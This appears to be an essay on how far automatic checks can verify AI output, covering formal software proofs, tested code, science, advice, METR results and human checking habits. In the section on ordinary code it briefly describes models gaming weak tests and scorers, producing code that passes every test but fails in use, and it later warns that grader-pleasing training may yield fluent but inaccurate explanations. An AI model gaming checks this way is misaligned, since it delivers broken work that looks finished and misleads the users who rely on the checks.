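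A model that often gives wrong answers can still be useful if there is a way to reject them. Ernest Ryu got a correct proof from a model that kept giving him wrong ones, and AlphaEvolve found record constructions by discarding thousands of bad programs. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same argument in *Prediction* about proofs that software works. He writes of language models that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. This holds only if the check covers what the user wants to know and the user can tolerate the failed attempts.

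Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, with the speedup concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies had deliberately targeted both areas, and software can easily check the answers. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It tests models without external tools, a setup that recent training had not focused on. One would expect this difference if training on checkable answers caused the gains. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a change.

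How much an automatic check can establish varies greatly from one kind of work to another:

| Kind of work | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software with a formal proof | The code has a stated property for every allowed input | Whether it is the right property |
| Ordinary code | The code passes the tests someone wrote | How it behaves in all other cases |
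| Science and engineering | The calculations are right and fit existing data | Whether the theory describes the world |
| Advice and judgment | Very little | Almost everything |

### Software with a formal proof

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

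The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to check for crashes. Such tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover them all. A program that reads just eight bytes has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which Claude then proved in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and in some cases it had to fix a bug before it could prove anything.

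EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (an assertion is a condition that a programmer has written into the code). The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. The same library compiled for another type of processor has different instructions and would need another proof.

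Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, so it could pass unless an assertion checked the picture. This is the software version of misformalization, in which a proof is valid but doesn't establish what users wanted to know. Starting from existing tests saved the team from writing a new specification for each library, but limited most of the proofs to what earlier testers had chosen to check. According to OpenNET, Claude proved a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, showing that it follows the published standard for the format.

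Google DeepMind took on more ambitious properties in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a current key cannot read earlier messages. An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

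The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. A person reading 1,000 lines a day could finish the specifications and rules in 26 working days, but would need 26 years for the proofs. The reader would also have to understand both cryptography and processors, because Lean cannot detect a security requirement that everyone forgot to write down.

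Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes this point about TLA+, a language for describing how a system changes over time. A user can require that no more than one traffic light is ever green, and a program can check whether a design meets that requirement. But a junction where every light stays red forever also meets it, so the designer has to add that each light eventually turns green. Wayne also warns that TLA+ cannot express some properties and that a correct design can still lead to incorrect code.

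Errors can also occur in software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) gives one side of a bitter dispute, in which Cryspen accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith and published its own account of what formal verification can and cannot do. Buyers of "verified" software need to ask which parts of the code have proofs and what the proofs establish.

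### Ordinary code with tests

Most code has no formal proof. Programmers instead test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A model can use these tests much as AlphaEvolve uses a scorer, rewriting its code until every test passes. It can also exploit gaps in the tests, as AlphaEvolve did with weak scorers, and produce code that passes them all but fails in use.

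Automatic tools are particularly poor at detecting logic bugs, in which software breaks one of the unstated rules for how it should work. For example, an online shop might let customers use the same discount code twice. A fuzz test wouldn't detect this, because the program doesn't crash or damage its memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Models can therefore do useful work on a problem without a general automatic check, but somebody still has to decide whether the reported behaviour is a mistake, which depends on how the software was meant to work.

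Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, combined ordinary bug-finding with formal methods. With a couple of short prompts, he had Claude Opus 5.5 translate some of the company's code into Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 sets of proposed fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them does not show that the code is correct. They say the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the Signal project also needed people to guide and approve its specifications.

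Even when a model's reports are mostly right, people may not have time to confirm them. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and had collected 23,019 possible security flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the figures for what happened next:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 |
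| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixes adopted by the projects | 97 |

The outside firms reviewed 8% of the possible flaws and confirmed 90.8% of those. If the same share of the other 21,119 were real, there would be about 19,200 real flaws and 1,900 false alarms, though the reviewed cases may not be typical. Anthropic says fewer flaws are fixed than found because too few people are available to check them. Tao describes the same kind of backlog in mathematics, but here attackers may find the flaws before they are fixed.

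### Science and engineering

In science and engineering, a program can check a calculation but not whether it describes the real object. For example, the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which was checked in Lean, shows that the equations allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit when a suitable smooth force acts on it. It doesn't show that water could ever do so, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and real water consists of molecules. The equations therefore stop describing water accurately at very small scales, and only experiments can show where that happens.

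Experiments are also much slower than Lean. When AlphaEvolve gave each program 100 seconds, one computer could test 864 programs in a day. If an experiment takes a week, a laboratory that runs one at a time gets 52 results in a year. Researchers can run experiments in parallel, or replace some with simulations, though they have to know how accurate the simulations are. Training on checkable answers relies on many attempts, so slow checks limit what a model can learn from its mistakes. Users also take longer to find those mistakes.

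Sometimes a check gives the wrong result for decades, as it did for Copernicus's theory. Theorems do not have this problem, because a correct proof is correct as soon as someone finds it.

Mathematicians also have a clear, agreed standard of correctness, which is why Edward Nelson's claim about arithmetic caused no lasting dispute. Few other fields have one, and fewer still have a program like Lean that can apply it. Two engineers can agree on every calculation for a bridge and still disagree about how severe a storm it should withstand. A formal proof could show that the bridge would survive a given wind speed under a given theory of materials, but people would still have to choose that speed and test the steel.

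### Advice and judgment

The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has compared tasks that programs can score with tasks that require judgment. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's programming and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

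Models did much worse on some tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised and called for much more work on open-ended tasks.

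These results give reason not to assume that a model that can complete a day of programming can also decide what to program, though METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The comparison is less exact than one between two sets of programming problems, because METR's own staff decided which tests were useful, and other experts might have been more generous. A score of zero would be easier to interpret if we knew how many tests designed by people would satisfy the same judges.

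Advice in general is hard to check. If a model recommends a research topic or a change of career, the user sees what happens after following the advice but not what would have happened otherwise. A good result may be luck, and it may take years to arrive. Checking the model's facts and calculations helps, but an argument made entirely of true statements can still leave out the most important consideration.

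### Does ability carry over?

Only part of a mathematician's work can be checked automatically, so mathematics offers some evidence about whether models' ability carries over to tasks that are harder to check. Models now write informal proofs that specialists accept, although no program can grade those proofs as reliably as Lean grades formal ones. Models have also succeeded at finding logic bugs. Together, these results suggest that ability carries over to closely related tasks.

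Models' progress in mathematics has carried over much less to explaining and crediting work. Calegari finds "some tremendous ideas" in the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October but calls them "atrociously written". A general improvement in reasoning should have helped with both the ideas and the writing, since they appear in the same papers.

Francesco Maggi, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin, sees a similar gap between Lean proofs and the prose meant to explain them. Maggi (2026) writes in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* that the longer a model's Lean proof is, the messier and less faithful its prose version seems to be. Readers can then have a correct proof that is too long to read and an explanation they cannot trust. He says nobody knows why models struggle with this translation, and thinks they may improve.

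The cause may be that there is no good automatic way to score explanations, or that companies have put less effort into them. Models may soon write much better if the main problem is effort. If it is scoring, progress will be slower, and a model trained to please human graders may learn to sound clear without being accurate.

Maggi gives another reason the mathematical results may not carry over to other fields. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis both have a vast literature whose ideas a model can combine. Models may do worse on subjects with little written about them, but outsiders cannot easily test this because companies disclose too little about how their models work. For a business deciding whether to enter a new market, there might be both little written about its situation and no quick way to check a model's answer.

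### Will people keep checking?

The better a model is, the less often a check finds an error. If each check takes ten minutes and one answer in ten is wrong, users who check everything find an error about every 100 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, they find one about every 33 hours, and many would stop checking well before then.

If users cut back on checking too early, a better model can leave them with more errors. Suppose a model gets ten out of 100 answers wrong, and a user checks every answer and catches 90% of the errors, so one remains. A newer model gets only two out of 100 wrong, so the user checks just a quarter of the answers and catches 90% of the errors in those. On average, about 1.55 errors now remain, 55% more than before.

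These numbers are illustrative and don't measure how people behave. In the security case, checks were missing because reviewers had too much to read, not because they were too confident. In both situations, users can focus on checking the answers that would do the most harm if wrong and check a random sample of the rest. A sample of 50 would include at least one wrong answer about 92% of the time if 5% of all the answers were wrong, but only about 39% of the time if 1% were.

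This assumes the user can recognize an error. The phase-retrieval researchers could recognize a sound strategy in a badly executed proof, but Liam Price needed specialists to confirm and explain the solution ChatGPT had given him. Price's success is also the kind of case that becomes famous. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons hears from readers who believe they have made a discovery with AI, and titled one post "Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong".

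That is an anecdote, but there is a plausible reason for it. Experts discard most of their wrong ideas before showing them to anyone. If one in ten of a model's answers is right, an expert who catches 90% of the wrong ones passes on about as many right answers as wrong ones. A novice using the same model who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones may pass on all of them.

Students are in a harder position than other novices because they are supposed to become the experts who check later answers. The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, says human expertise will remain essential for tasks that include assessing the reliability of AI-generated results. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes this from the announcement of the Academy's report, which also makes education and independent verification priorities. If students let models do the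 exercises that used to teach them how proofs fail, fewer people will be able to check results.

The mathematician Tarik Aougab writes in *Navigating the AI Crisis* (2026) that some advisers are telling students to stop learning mathematics the old way and adapt completely to AI. He considers this as misguided as giving up teaching integration when the program Mathematica came out. He cannot remember ever needing to solve a differential equation exactly in his research, but he thinks practising this helped him develop as a mathematician. He advises students to keep working through standard texts and difficult exercises, alone and in groups, while also learning what AI can do in their field.

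His comparison with Mathematica is partly reassuring, because mathematicians still learn to integrate decades after software could do it for them. But a student using Mathematica still had to work out which integral to calculate and what to do with the answer, whereas a current model can do the whole exercise. Aougab's advice comes from experience, and he gives no data on whether students are losing skills. Teachers could test for this by giving students proofs with planted errors, as researchers have done with model graders, and comparing how well students who learned with and without a model find them.
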